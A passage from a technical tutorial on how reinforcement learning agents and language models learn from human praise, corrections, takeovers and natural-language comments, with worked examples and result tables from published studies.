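Left still gets 0.94, but straight, which has no labels, now gets 0.5, and the robot turns left with probability only 0.45. Under this formula, praise can at most double an action's odds against an unlabelled one, while enough criticism can reduce those odds by any factor. A single "wrong" for going straight would raise the probability of turning left to 0.67. Cederborg and colleagues used this version, so a designer copying a formula should check which assumption it makes.

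In Griffith and colleagues' experiments, π_R comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for the value of each action instead of a single estimate. The algorithm draws many samples from these distributions and sets each action's probability in π_R to the fraction of samples in which that action has the highest value. When the agent has little experience, π_R is nearly even, so the human labels mostly determine which action it chooses. As the agent becomes more certain, its own experience has more influence on the choice, without a preset schedule for shifting the balance.

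A NeurIPS reviewer of the Advise paper objected that counting labels still turns them into values. The algebra supports this for agents that choose each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Multiplying the action probabilities by π_F from the one-right-action formula is the same as adding τ × ln(C/(1 − C)) to Q for every net label. Advise is therefore a kind of action biasing in which the trainer's accuracy sets the weight. At a temperature of 1.5, which Cederborg and colleagues used, and a C of 0.8, each net label adds about 2 points to an action's value.

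### Labels that are rare or wrong

Griffith and colleagues compared the four methods on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. A simulated trainer labelled the agent's actions, which let them vary how often the labels came and how often they were correct. The table shows the reward collected over 300 games, averaged over 500 runs. A value of 0 means no improvement over learning without feedback, and 1 is the maximum possible. Each cell gives the Pac-Man result first and the Frogger result second.

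| Labels | Policy shaping (Advise) | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, all correct | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.11 | 0.34, 0.07 |
| On 10% of actions, all correct | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| On 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.05 | −0.18, 0.01 |
| On every action, 55% correct | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.33, 0.05 | −0.47, 0.00 | −2.87, −0.32 |

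(The paper's own table swaps the settings for the 10% and 55% conditions; the rows here follow its text.)

Advise gained the most when the labels were plentiful and correct, and did almost no harm when they were nearly worthless. Control sharing did badly in the last row because its weight grows with the number of labels, however unreliable they are. Reward shaping produced loops. In Frogger, any label worth more than 1 point could trap the agent in an endless loop, and in Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost came near.

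The comparison favours Advise, because it received the true value of C. The researchers tuned the other methods on perfect labels and kept those settings when the labels got worse. They acknowledge that other settings might have done better. For action biasing in Pac-Man, a label worth 1,000 points helped when 80% of labels were correct but seriously harmed performance when 55% were.

They also tested Advise with incorrect estimates of C. When 80% of labels were correct, an estimate of 0.55 removed most of the benefit, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning. They warn, however, that overestimating C can worsen the final policy, especially when labels are rare. If the estimate is exactly 1, a single mistaken "wrong" label rules out an action until a "right" label cancels it.

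Repeated mistakes by real trainers are a stronger reason to keep the estimate of C low. Advise treats every label as independent evidence, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If C is 0.8, Advise treats five repeats of the same mistake as odds of 1,024 to 1 that the mistaken judgment is right. A designer can estimate C from the share of correct answers the trainer gives in a pilot, then round it down.

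### Tests with people and with larger tasks

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with their volunteers' labels for recorded Pac-Man moves, setting C at 0.7 for everyone. On the first of two test boards, agents averaged 426 points over 1,000 games without a trainer, 444 with a simulated trainer's labels and 462 with the volunteers' labels. The order was the same on the second board. Q-learning always solved these boards eventually, so the labels sped up learning but did not improve the final policy.

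The volunteers labelled a paused video, so the agent always knew which action a label referred to. Advise has no way to handle late labels and would need something like TAMER's credit windows. Cederborg and colleagues showed that policy shaping works with real people's judgements, but they did not run action biasing on the same labels, so the study does not show that policy shaping uses those judgements better than other methods do.

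Counting labels also fails when the agent almost never sees the same state twice, as with a robot arm that moves continuously. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the count with a neural network that estimates y, the probability that an action is right. Training assigns a "right" label the probability yC + (1 − y)(1 − C), where C is the probability that a label is correct. If C is 0.8, a "right" label has a 20% chance even when y is 0, so one surprising label cannot change the network much.

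They tested this on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. A simulated trainer gave feedback for the first 10,000 steps. They compared the method with DQN-TAMER, which combines a TAMER-style model with values learned from the task reward. The table shows how much total reward changed relative to learning from the task reward alone, averaged over 100 random choices of settings.

| Correct labels | Deep policy shaping | DQN-TAMER |
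|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% |

Of these changes, only the 16% gain and the 6% loss were statistically significant. Averaging over random settings is a sensible test because a designer can rarely repeat human training just to tune an algorithm. With the best of ten settings and 60% correct labels, DQN-TAMER performed slightly better, but not significantly so.

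### Where a 2026 survey places these methods

Bahrpeyma's survey sorts methods by what they do to the task reward. TAMER and Deep TAMER replace it with predicted human feedback. Policy shaping and COACH leave the agent's reward unchanged and use feedback to guide its choices or policy updates. The survey classifies none of the four as reward shaping in the strict sense of adding a term to the task reward, so the 1999 guarantee does not apply to them. It lists only experimental support for policy shaping, while PIES has a proof that the agent recovers the optimal policy in the limit.

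None of the reward-shaping methods in the survey's comparison gets its changing bonus from a live trainer. The survey does not claim to be exhaustive, and such methods do exist, such as GUIDE, which adds a person's scores to the task reward. For live feedback, Bahrpeyma recommends advice that acts on the agent's choices and loses influence over time, rather than a model of the trainer's rewards. The results in Pac-Man and Frogger support this recommendation, although nearly all of the evidence comes from simulated trainers.

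### Fading the trainer out

The simplest way to reduce the trainer's influence is a fixed schedule. Wei and colleagues limit how far the network's probabilities can move from 0.5 and shrink that limit at every step, so that it halves every 23,000 to 231,000 steps, depending on the setting. But a fixed schedule is the same whether the advice is good or bad. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes PIES for this, because the agent can waste time on bad advice and lose good advice too early.

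A schedule that suits one task can also fail on a larger one. In Griffith and colleagues' experiments, the weight from a single label fell to zero after 1,000 steps. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping had almost no effect, probably because the agent rarely returned to a labelled state in time. Advise still helped because its labels do not expire, but the researchers had to adjust its exploration by hand because Bayesian Q-learning's estimates became certain too quickly.

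A designer has to fade potential-based bonuses carefully. Suppose the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 while the robot is in the corridor. If the program multiplies each bonus by the current weight, the robot gains 4.5 on entering and later loses only 2.25 in discounted terms, so turning left is worth 2.25 too much. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), which weights each potential separately. Here w is the weight when the agent leaves a state and w′ is the weight when it arrives in the next one. The robot then gains 2.25 on entering and later loses the same discounted amount.

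It is safer to decide when to fade the feedback by measuring the agent's performance. The designer can periodically pause learning and run the agent with and without the feedback's influence. If the agent earns as much task reward without the feedback, the designer can reduce the feedback's weight, and restore it if the task reward later falls. This test cannot detect anything that the task reward leaves out. If the trainer has been teaching the robot to keep clear of people, then before fading the feedback, the designer should change the task reward to penalize passing too close to them. Otherwise, the designer should keep the feedback and accept the trainer's errors along with it.

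### When one signal drowns the other

Human feedback and the programmed reward can be badly out of proportion without this showing in the agent's total reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring them separately and warns that automatically rescaling their sum during training can change the balance between them. Designers can judge the size of the feedback term by comparing it with the gap between the two highest action values. For the coffee robot that gap is 3, so a bonus of 4 for crossing the rug overrides the task reward, even though it looks small beside the +10 for a delivery.

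With action biasing or policy shaping, the designer can also log which action the agent would have chosen from the human feedback alone and which from the task reward alone, then count how often it follows the feedback when the two differ. If it still does so nearly every time late in training, the feedback is overriding the task reward. If it almost never does so at the start, the trainer is wasting effort. Reward shaping mixes the signals before the agent learns from them, so the designer has to train a second agent without feedback to make the same comparison.

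The designer can also check the feedback by training an agent on the same labels shuffled among the actions. If this agent learns just as well, the real labels aren't helping. If praise keeps rising while the task reward stays flat, the designer should watch the agent for loops before collecting more feedback.

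## Learning from corrections that name a better action

When the coffee robot chooses between the two ways out of the hall, "bad" is enough to tell it to take the other one. When it steers along the corridor, it can choose any angle, so "bad" rules out little more than the angle it chose. The correction "more left" also rules out every angle to the right of that one, and "eight degrees more left" gives the angle it should have chosen.

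*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) calls an instruction like "more left" a relative correction, because it gives a direction relative to the agent's action. An absolute correction gives the action the agent should have taken. A score can show how much a mistake mattered, but neither kind of correction does. A trainer may say the same "left, not straight" whether going straight would waste two seconds or lose the whole cup.

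### Turning "more left" into a number

In 2015, Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar proposed COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH) for actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. It is unrelated to the actor-critic method also called COACH. The trainer occasionally says "more" or "less", which the program stores as h = +1 or −1. The program then multiplies h by a fixed amount e that the designer chooses to get an error signal.

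The method also learns to predict the trainer's corrections. If the trainer keeps correcting in one direction, the prediction H moves towards +1 or −1 and the steps get larger. If the trainer alternates, H stays near zero and the steps get smaller, which allows fine adjustment. For a single bend in the corridor, the update given in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) comes down to two lines:

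H ← H + β × (h − H)

angle ← angle + (|H| + c) × h × e

β sets how fast the prediction changes, and c is a small constant that stops the steps from vanishing. In the full method, the angle and the prediction are both weighted sums of features, so a correction in one bend also changes the steering in similar bends.

Suppose the robot steers 2° left into a bend that needs 10°. Angles to the left are positive, e is 4°, β is 0.5, c is 0.1 and H starts at 0. When the trainer says "more left", H rises to 0.5. The steering angle then increases by (0.5 + 0.1) × 1 × 4° = 2.4°, so the robot will steer 4.4° left next time.

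| Correction | New H | Change | New angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More left" | 0.50 | +2.4° | 4.4° |
| "More left" | 0.75 | +3.4° | 7.8° |
| "More left" | 0.875 | +3.9° | 11.7° |
| "More right" | −0.0625 | −0.65° | 11.05° |

The third correction overshoots, and the change of direction then produces a much smaller step.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to camera images in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*. Their version, D-COACH, is also unrelated to the Deep COACH that learned from evaluations in Minecraft. D-COACH replaces H with a memory of past corrections. Each correction becomes a training label equal to the agent's action plus the error, which is 2° + 4° = 6° for the first correction above. The network immediately takes a step towards that label, then trains on a random sample of earlier labels.

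With a simulated trainer, agents that had the memory learned more from corrections that were wrong 20% of the time than agents without it learned from perfect corrections. In a simulated car race, an experienced trainer spent about 75 minutes correcting one agent, which then averaged 903 points. The task counts as solved at 900, and the best published reinforcement learning result the researchers listed was 906.

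### When old corrections become wrong

Once the robot has learned to steer at 10°, a label of 6° still stored in the memory pulls it back towards its old mistake. Designers often keep only recent corrections to limit this problem, but that wastes the trainer's earlier work.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each correction as a set of acceptable actions. In the simplest version of their method, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), the set contains every action that is closer to the suggested one than to the agent's. If the robot steers at 2° and the trainer says "more left", the suggested angle is 6° and the set contains every angle above 4°. If the trainer later says "more right" at 14°, the suggested angle is 10° and the set contains every angle below 12°. Together, the two corrections leave a range of 4° to 12°, so the first is still useful after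 the robot has improved. The set can exclude the right answer if the correction size e is too large. For example, if a bend needs 10° and the trainer says "more left" at 9°, the suggested angle is 13° and the set contains only angles above 11°.

In four simulated robot-arm tasks where a simulated trainer gave only directions, CLIC succeeded 93% of the time on average and D-COACH 39%. Part of the gap came from CLIC's more flexible policy, which can represent several separate good actions. With a simple policy, CLIC averaged 65%, and on one task it did worse than D-COACH (7% against 24%). A variant designed for absolute corrections never succeeded when it received directions, so the designer has to know which kind of correction the trainer gives.

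### Advice that lasts for a few seconds

A trainer who has to say "right" at every step will soon get tired of it. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, let each piece of advice persist, like a push that keeps an object moving until friction stops it. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. When the trainer says "right", the agent moves right immediately.
2. It keeps moving right for S steps and stores "right" for every state on the way that has no advice yet.
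3. When it returns to one of these states, it follows the stored advice. Newer advice for that state replaces the old.
4. Everywhere else, it chooses for itself with Bayesian Q-learning, the method that learned from the task reward in the policy shaping experiments.

S is the number of seconds the advice should last multiplied by the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with 2 to 8 seconds. The agent obeys live advice at once, so live advice is partly a command, and only the stored advice works as feedback that does not act on the environment.

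The algorithm was tested in a game where the agent must find an injured person and take him to the exit past a radiation leak. With S set to 5, the instructions "down" and "right" were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps every time, with a reward of 102. With four instructions, it avoided the radiation and finished in 12 steps, with a reward of 100. An agent that learned only from the task reward would eventually prefer the route beside the leak. An agent that stores the advice keeps taking the detour, which is right if the reward undervalues safety but wrong if the trainer has made a mistake.

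Krening and Feigh then had 24 people train two agents each, one with this method and one with policy shaping, which learned from spoken praise and criticism. The advised agent earned more reward (p < 0.001) and took less time to train (p < 0.001). On scales from 0 to 10, people rated it less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent (p < 0.001) and clearer in how it used their input (p < 0.001). The number of instructions did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). The participants' responses suggested that frustration depended mainly on whether the agent made them feel powerless, whether its choices were clear, how complicated the instructions had to be and whether it acted on them immediately. The participants did not mention reward or training time as factors.

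The experiment changed several things at once. The advised agent obeyed immediately and had to recognise only four words, while the other agent relied on software trained on film reviews to decide whether a remark was positive. The results support the advised agent's design as a whole, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from naming a better action.

### Corrections and a reward that are both imperfect

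Newtonian Action Advice always puts the trainer's advice ahead of the task reward. ICoPro, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), uses each to correct the other. It assumes that the agent has a finite number of actions, that the task reward only roughly matches what the designer wants, and that the trainer is sometimes wrong. It works best if the reward and the trainer are wrong in different situations. Jiang and colleagues do not yet have a theory of when the method guarantees a good result.

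The agent repeats three phases. In the first, it acts for a while, and the trainer then reviews short recordings of what it did. In each recording, the trainer can pick a step and name a better action, or leave the recording uncorrected. The agent never carries out these corrections during the recording, so they fit the definition of non-physical feedback.

In the second phase, the agent adjusts its action values to agree with the corrections. For a state s in which the trainer named action c, the loss is

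M = max over a of [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s,c)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the named action and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose the robot's value estimates are 6.00 for going straight and 5.90 for turning left, and the trainer says "left". The loss is 6.05 − 5.90 = 0.15, and it reaches zero only when the estimate for left is at least 0.05 higher than the estimate for straight. The margin is the same for every correction, whether the mistake was fatal or merely clumsy. This phase ends when the agent's preferred action matches more than 98% of the corrections.

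The third phase brings in the task reward by minimising

L = L₁ + Lₙ + 0.5 × M(corrections) + 0.5 × M(own choices)

L₁ is the usual Q-learning error, which compares each action value with the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Lₙ does the same over several steps, usually 20, which spreads the effect of a correction to earlier states more quickly. The third term stops the agent from forgetting the corrections, which it might otherwise do because it has no experience of the actions they name. The last term treats the choices of a recent copy of the agent as corrections for states the trainer hasn't labelled. This keeps learning stable and reduces the number of corrections needed.

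The table shows scores in seven Atari games, where a simulated trainer corrected less than 1% of the agent's steps. The "corrections alone" column gives the score of the better of two methods that did not use the reward.

| Game | Simulated trainer | Reward alone | Corrections alone | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Battlezone | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,573 | 20,030 |
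| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 |

ICoPro did best or tied for best in every game. The simulated trainers had learned from the same simplified reward as the agent, with more practice, so these results are better evidence that ICoPro speeds up learning than that it can repair a bad reward.

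ICoPro also coped well with random mistakes. In Boxing, Seaquest and a motorway driving simulator, it still performed well when fewer than 25% of the corrections were random. In Pong, corrections from a trainer that scored about −15 still produced agents that scored above +10. With a bad enough trainer, though, extra corrections could make the agent worse.

A small study with real people is a better test of an incomplete reward. In Seaquest, the reward did not properly credit rescuing divers. With fewer than 500 human corrections, the agent rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 for the simulated trainer and 2.1 for an agent that only imitated the same corrections. On the motorway, where the reward only penalised crashes, people taught the car to overtake at high speed. It crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for imitation alone. The simulated trainer drove more slowly and crashed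 in only 10%.

Jiang and colleagues also tried giving a reward of −1 for each corrected action and 0 for everything else. With so few corrections, the agent learned nothing. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık similarly criticizes methods that treat every intervention as the same penalty, because they lose the information about how the person corrected the robot.

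### Saying "left" and taking the wheel

If the trainer says "left" while the robot crosses the rug, and only the learning algorithm receives the correction, the robot keeps going and may spill the coffee. The recording then shows what the robot's own policy leads to, along with a better action. If the trainer instead grabs the joystick and steers the robot into the corridor, the cup is safe, but the recording contains states that the robot might never have reached by itself and doesn't show whether it would have spilled the coffee. Unlike the spoken correction, the takeover shows what happens after the better action.

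In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how good these takeovers are. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and controlled it for about 40,000 steps in total. They mostly took over after the robot had stopped making progress, and a single bad action was a poor predictor of when they would step in.

The researchers compared people's actions during takeovers with those of a well-trained agent. On average, an action during a takeover implied a time to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best action did, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations by people. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Slow, careful movements score poorly on this measure. Some of the clumsiness also probably came from the hand controller, which a spoken correction would avoid. Even so,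 an agent that copies every takeover exactly will copy many mistakes.

Q-OIL uses takeovers as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus to the reward for each step under human control, and imitates those steps only weakly. Ordinary value learning would pass this bonus back to earlier states, so getting stuck would look valuable because it leads to a takeover. Q-OIL prevents this by learning two sets of action values. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other includes only the task reward. Both sets use the task-only values to estimate the value of the next state, so the bonus does not pass back to the states before the takeover.

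On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. The strongest competing method, which combined imitation of takeovers with reinforcement learning, never succeeded. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the competing method in 3. During training on the backpack task, a person controlled the robot for 18% of steps with Q-OIL and 25% with the competing method.

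When a person controls the robot for much of its training, success during training is weak evidence of how well the robot can act alone. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reserves stretches of training in which the robot has to act without help, and measures its progress there. Spoken corrections that reach only the learning algorithm don't need this precaution, because the agent chooses every action itself.

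Takeover data can also record that one action was better than another, as a spoken correction does. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows the trainer the robot's planned movement before it happens. If the trainer takes over, the system stores the cancelled plan with the trainer's movement from the same position, so the robot learns that the trainer's movement was better than its plan.

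Spoken corrections are the better choice when mistakes do little harm or the trainer can work from recordings. Takeovers are worth the extra effort when a mistake could hurt someone or break the robot, or when the robot never reaches useful states by itself.

### How corrections fail

Some corrections suit the trainer's body or viewpoint but not the agent's. A trainer who faces the robot may say "left" and mean the robot's right. Few people can think in terms of separate speeds for two wheels. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, had trainers correct a small wheeled robot's forward and turning speeds, which a program converted into wheel speeds. The same problem arises when a person takes over control of a robot. *ROVE* (2026) treats human control of humanoid robots as mixed in quality, and describes earlier work in which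 a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot's hand jump and perform worse afterwards.

In testing, a jump like this appears in the log as a sudden change in the commanded position when control switches. A difference in viewpoint is harder to spot. If the trainer can see someone coming round a corner and the robot's camera can't, the robot gets different corrections for identical images and may slow down at random in an empty corridor. To check for this, the designer can have the trainer correct the same recordings again while seeing only the robot's camera view, and count how many corrections change.

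A correction can also address the result of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. People tend to step in once progress has stalled, so their corrections mostly come after the real mistake. If the robot enters the bend too fast, "more left" at the wall teaches it to scrape past but not to slow down beforehand. The robot then recovers more often but gets into trouble just as often, and the trainer keeps making the same correction in the same place. Counting only finished deliveries won't reveal this, so the designer should also count how often the robot reaches the spot where the corrections begin. The trainer can then go back through the recording and correct the earlier step.

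Finally, the algorithm may apply a correction too widely. In one of Krening and Feigh's simulations, the agent received advice at random on 20% of its steps and followed each piece for five steps. It did better at first than an agent that followed advice for one step, but ended up with less reward because it had stored advice for squares where that advice led into a wall. A correction can also affect parts of the action the trainer didn't mean to change. In the car race, D-COACH's "left" command also reduced the acceleration, which helped human trainers but would be wrong for a car that was already too slow.

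Overall scores can hide this failure, because gains in the corrected situations offset losses elsewhere. Before training, the designer should save a set of situations the agent already handles well, including some that look similar to those the trainer will correct. After each batch of corrections, the designer should test the agent on this set without the trainer's help. If the agent now turns left where it used to correctly go straight, the designer can shorten how long advice lasts or ask the trainer for a few corrections that show where the agent should stop turning left.

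## Learning from comments in ordinary language

A correction gives a better action for one situation, while a comment can also give the reason, which may apply in situations the trainer has never seen. If the trainer tells the coffee robot, "Use the corridor, because that rug slips", the robot could in principle learn to avoid slippery rugs in other buildings. The learning algorithm has to work out which things the words refer to and whether the trainer likes them.

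### Working out what the speaker values

Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, split each remark into a sentiment, which is a number for how positive the remark is, and the features the sentiment is about. They tested this in a game where a learner has eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and +10 points. Only the teacher can see the values. An object's colour determines whether it gains or loses points, and its shape determines how many. After each of ten rounds, the teacher can type anything.

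The form of a remark determines which features it is about. An evaluation such as "Good job" is about the objects the robot has just collected. A correction such as "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in that corner. A description such as "Yellow is bad" is about yellow objects in general.

The algorithm then assumes that the sentiment ζ roughly equals the average value of the things the remark is about:

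ζ = f · w + noise

Here w lists the value of each kind of object, and f gives equal weight to each kind the remark covers. The estimate of each value starts at 0, with a standard deviation of 5, and the algorithm updates it by Bayes' rule after each remark.

Suppose the teacher writes, "pink is good, but go for the squares". The program splits this comment at the comma. If it scores "pink is good" at +13 on a scale from −30 to +30, the estimate for every pink shape rises to about 12. "Go for the squares" contains no positive or negative word, so its sentiment is 0, and a literal learner treats it as evidence that squares are worth nothing. The table shows the calculation with the paper's settings, assuming the second half of the comment is about squares of all three colours.

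| Kind of object | After "pink is good" | After "go for the squares", taken literally | The same, with neutral remarks counted as +15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink squares | 12.3 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Pink circles and triangles | 12.3 | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| Blue and yellow squares | 0 | −4.3 | 11.4 |

Although the teacher said to go for the squares, the literal learner learns to prefer pink circles and triangles to pink squares, and it avoids blue and yellow squares. Sumers and colleagues' "pragmatic" learner fixes this by assuming that people usually mention things because they are good, so it gives neutral remarks a sentiment of +15. It also lowers its estimates for anything a remark doesn't mention, a step not shown in the table.

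In a live test, 148 people each taught one of three programs. On average, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic learner earned 42.8% (p = 0.019 for the difference). The third, a small neural network trained on earlier conversations between human teachers and learners, earned 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3% in an earlier experiment, but they could also see their scores, while the programs had only the comments.

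These comments came from real people, and the researchers kept the confused and irrelevant ones. In the conversations between humans, 63% of rounds contained an evaluation, 34% a description and only 6% a correction. Teachers tended to describe at first and to evaluate once the learner had improved. Descriptions were the most useful to the pragmatic learner, which scored 58.2% on test levels when it learned from descriptions alone and 50.4% from evaluations alone.

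The method's main weakness is that someone has to list the features and write rules for recognising them. Sumers and colleagues could do this for a few colours, shapes and corners. A teacher who cared about any other feature could not have explained it to these programs.

### Comments that a language model can use directly

A language model can respond to a comment without a list of features. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the conversation so far is the state and each token is an action. If a user writes "too long", the model will usually write a shorter second answer. But if nothing else happens, the comment has only acted as an instruction, and the next user will get a long answer again. The model has learned from the comment only if it then writes better first answers, before anyone comments.

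Rewarding the model for good answers before and after a comment often fails to achieve this. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that this training improved second answers, but on most tasks first answers were about as good as after training without comments. Each method below uses comments to improve first answers in a different way.

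### Asking for an answer that earns praise

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) teach a model which kinds of answer receive which comments, and call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

1. The model answers a question, and a critic comments on the answer.
2. The program puts the comment in front of the question and trains the model to produce the same answer again.
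3. When someone uses the trained model, the program puts praise such as "correct and clear" in front of the new question.

Bad answers are useful here because they teach the model what to avoid when the program asks for praise. Ideally, the trained model follows this rule:

π(answer | question, comment) ∝ π_old(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" on 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With that comment in front of the question, the probability of a correct answer rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69%.

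In a second stage, the program puts praise before each question, the model answers, and the critic comments on the new answer. If the answer is poor, the program stores it with the critic's new comment in place of the praise, and the model learns from that pair.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with comments from another model, GPT-5-nano. They mainly compared this method with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. GPT-5-nano also supplied the scores for GRPO. The table shows average accuracy.

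| Training | Five maths tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Comments therefore worked about as well as the best use of scores, but not clearly better. The method also relied on some scoring, because Luo and colleagues picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each question for the first stage, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

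The model learned what the comments meant. On one maths test, it got 68.5% right with a favourable comment in front of the question and 17.1% with a damning one. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-nano imitated either a professional reviewer or an ordinary user who made remarks like "I'm not completely sure about the logic". The reviewer's comments led to 35.3% accuracy in maths and the user's to 32.8%. This suggests that the method can work with vague comments, but real users may also be mistaken or talk about something else.

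When the program asked for concise answers, the critic praised short ones, and training on those answers made the next ones even shorter. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to stop this.

### Learning to do without the comment

Song and colleagues train a model that sees only the question to write the improved answer it would have written after also seeing a comment. This is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model without extra information learns to match the same model with it.

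1. The model writes several first answers to a question, and a critic comments on each.
2. The model writes second answers with the question, its first answer and the comment in view.
3. A scoring rule grades all the answers.
4. The program makes each second answer more or less probable as a response to the question alone. The size of the change depends on the answer's score minus the average score of the *first* answers.

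Suppose a quarter of the model's first answers are right, and the comments help it get all the second answers right. Each second answer then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO usually compares the second answers with their own average, which would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing even though most of its first answers were wrong.

To avoid bias, the program should also multiply each weight by the ratio of the second answer's probability without the comment to its probability with it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so it can become tiny for a long answer. If each of 100 tokens is 10% less likely without the comment, the answer's weight is multiplied by about 0.00003. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the ratio out, though this introduces some bias.

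Their other method trains the model to predict the critic's comment on its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Predicting a comment such as "you assumed that both speakers were lying" lets the model learn from a failed attempt, even if it never sees a correct one. The model can also criticise and revise its own answers later, although the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote all the comments. The table shows how often the first answer was right.

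| Task | Before training | GRPO without comments | GRPO with comments | Self-distillation | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

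The gains were large on puzzles and modest on maths. On a creative writing test that a model scored from 1 to 10, self-distillation reached 8.80, compared with 6.83 for GRPO without comments.

When Song and colleagues also replaced each comment with only a statement of whether the model's answer was correct, self-distillation worked much less well, so the content of the comments mattered. However, the critic was almost 30 times the size of the learner, and its comments may have passed on its own ability to solve the problems. A person who can tell that an answer is wrong, but not why, could not provide the same help.

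### Combining comments on several attempts

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method that shows the model all its failed attempts at a question together, each with its critique. The model can then combine, for example, the good start of one attempt with the good ending of another. If every original attempt failed, GOLF replaces one of them with a successful revision before training on the group. Without this replacement, every answer's score would equal the group average, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. GOLF also trains the model to revise better.

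On open-ended tasks such as chat and creative writing, GOLF raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 24.3 to 50.2. The best competing method, which used critiques of single attempts, reached 40.9. The gap was much smaller with Qwen-3-8B, a stronger starting model: GOLF scored 69.3 and the best competitor 67.1. Removing the critiques cut performance on these tasks by 18.9%, and removing the other attempts cut it by 12.2%. In maths, removing the other attempts lowered performance slightly more than removing the critiques (6.6% against 4.9%).

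None of the critiques came from people. Qwen3-235B wrote them for the open-ended tasks. For the maths tasks, the critic had the correct answers, and for the instruction-following tasks, a program turned the output of automatic checks into sentences. The results show what accurate critiques can do, but a human trainer will rarely have the correct answers.

### Learning from users' replies

People who use a chatbot often comment on its answers without being asked. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these replies without turning them into scores or generating new answers. The program takes the answer the model gave and calculates how probable each of its tokens would have been if the model had already seen the user's reply. The training signal for token yᵢ is

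Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, and o is the user's reply. A token gets a positive signal if the reply makes it more probable and a negative signal if the reply makes it less probable.

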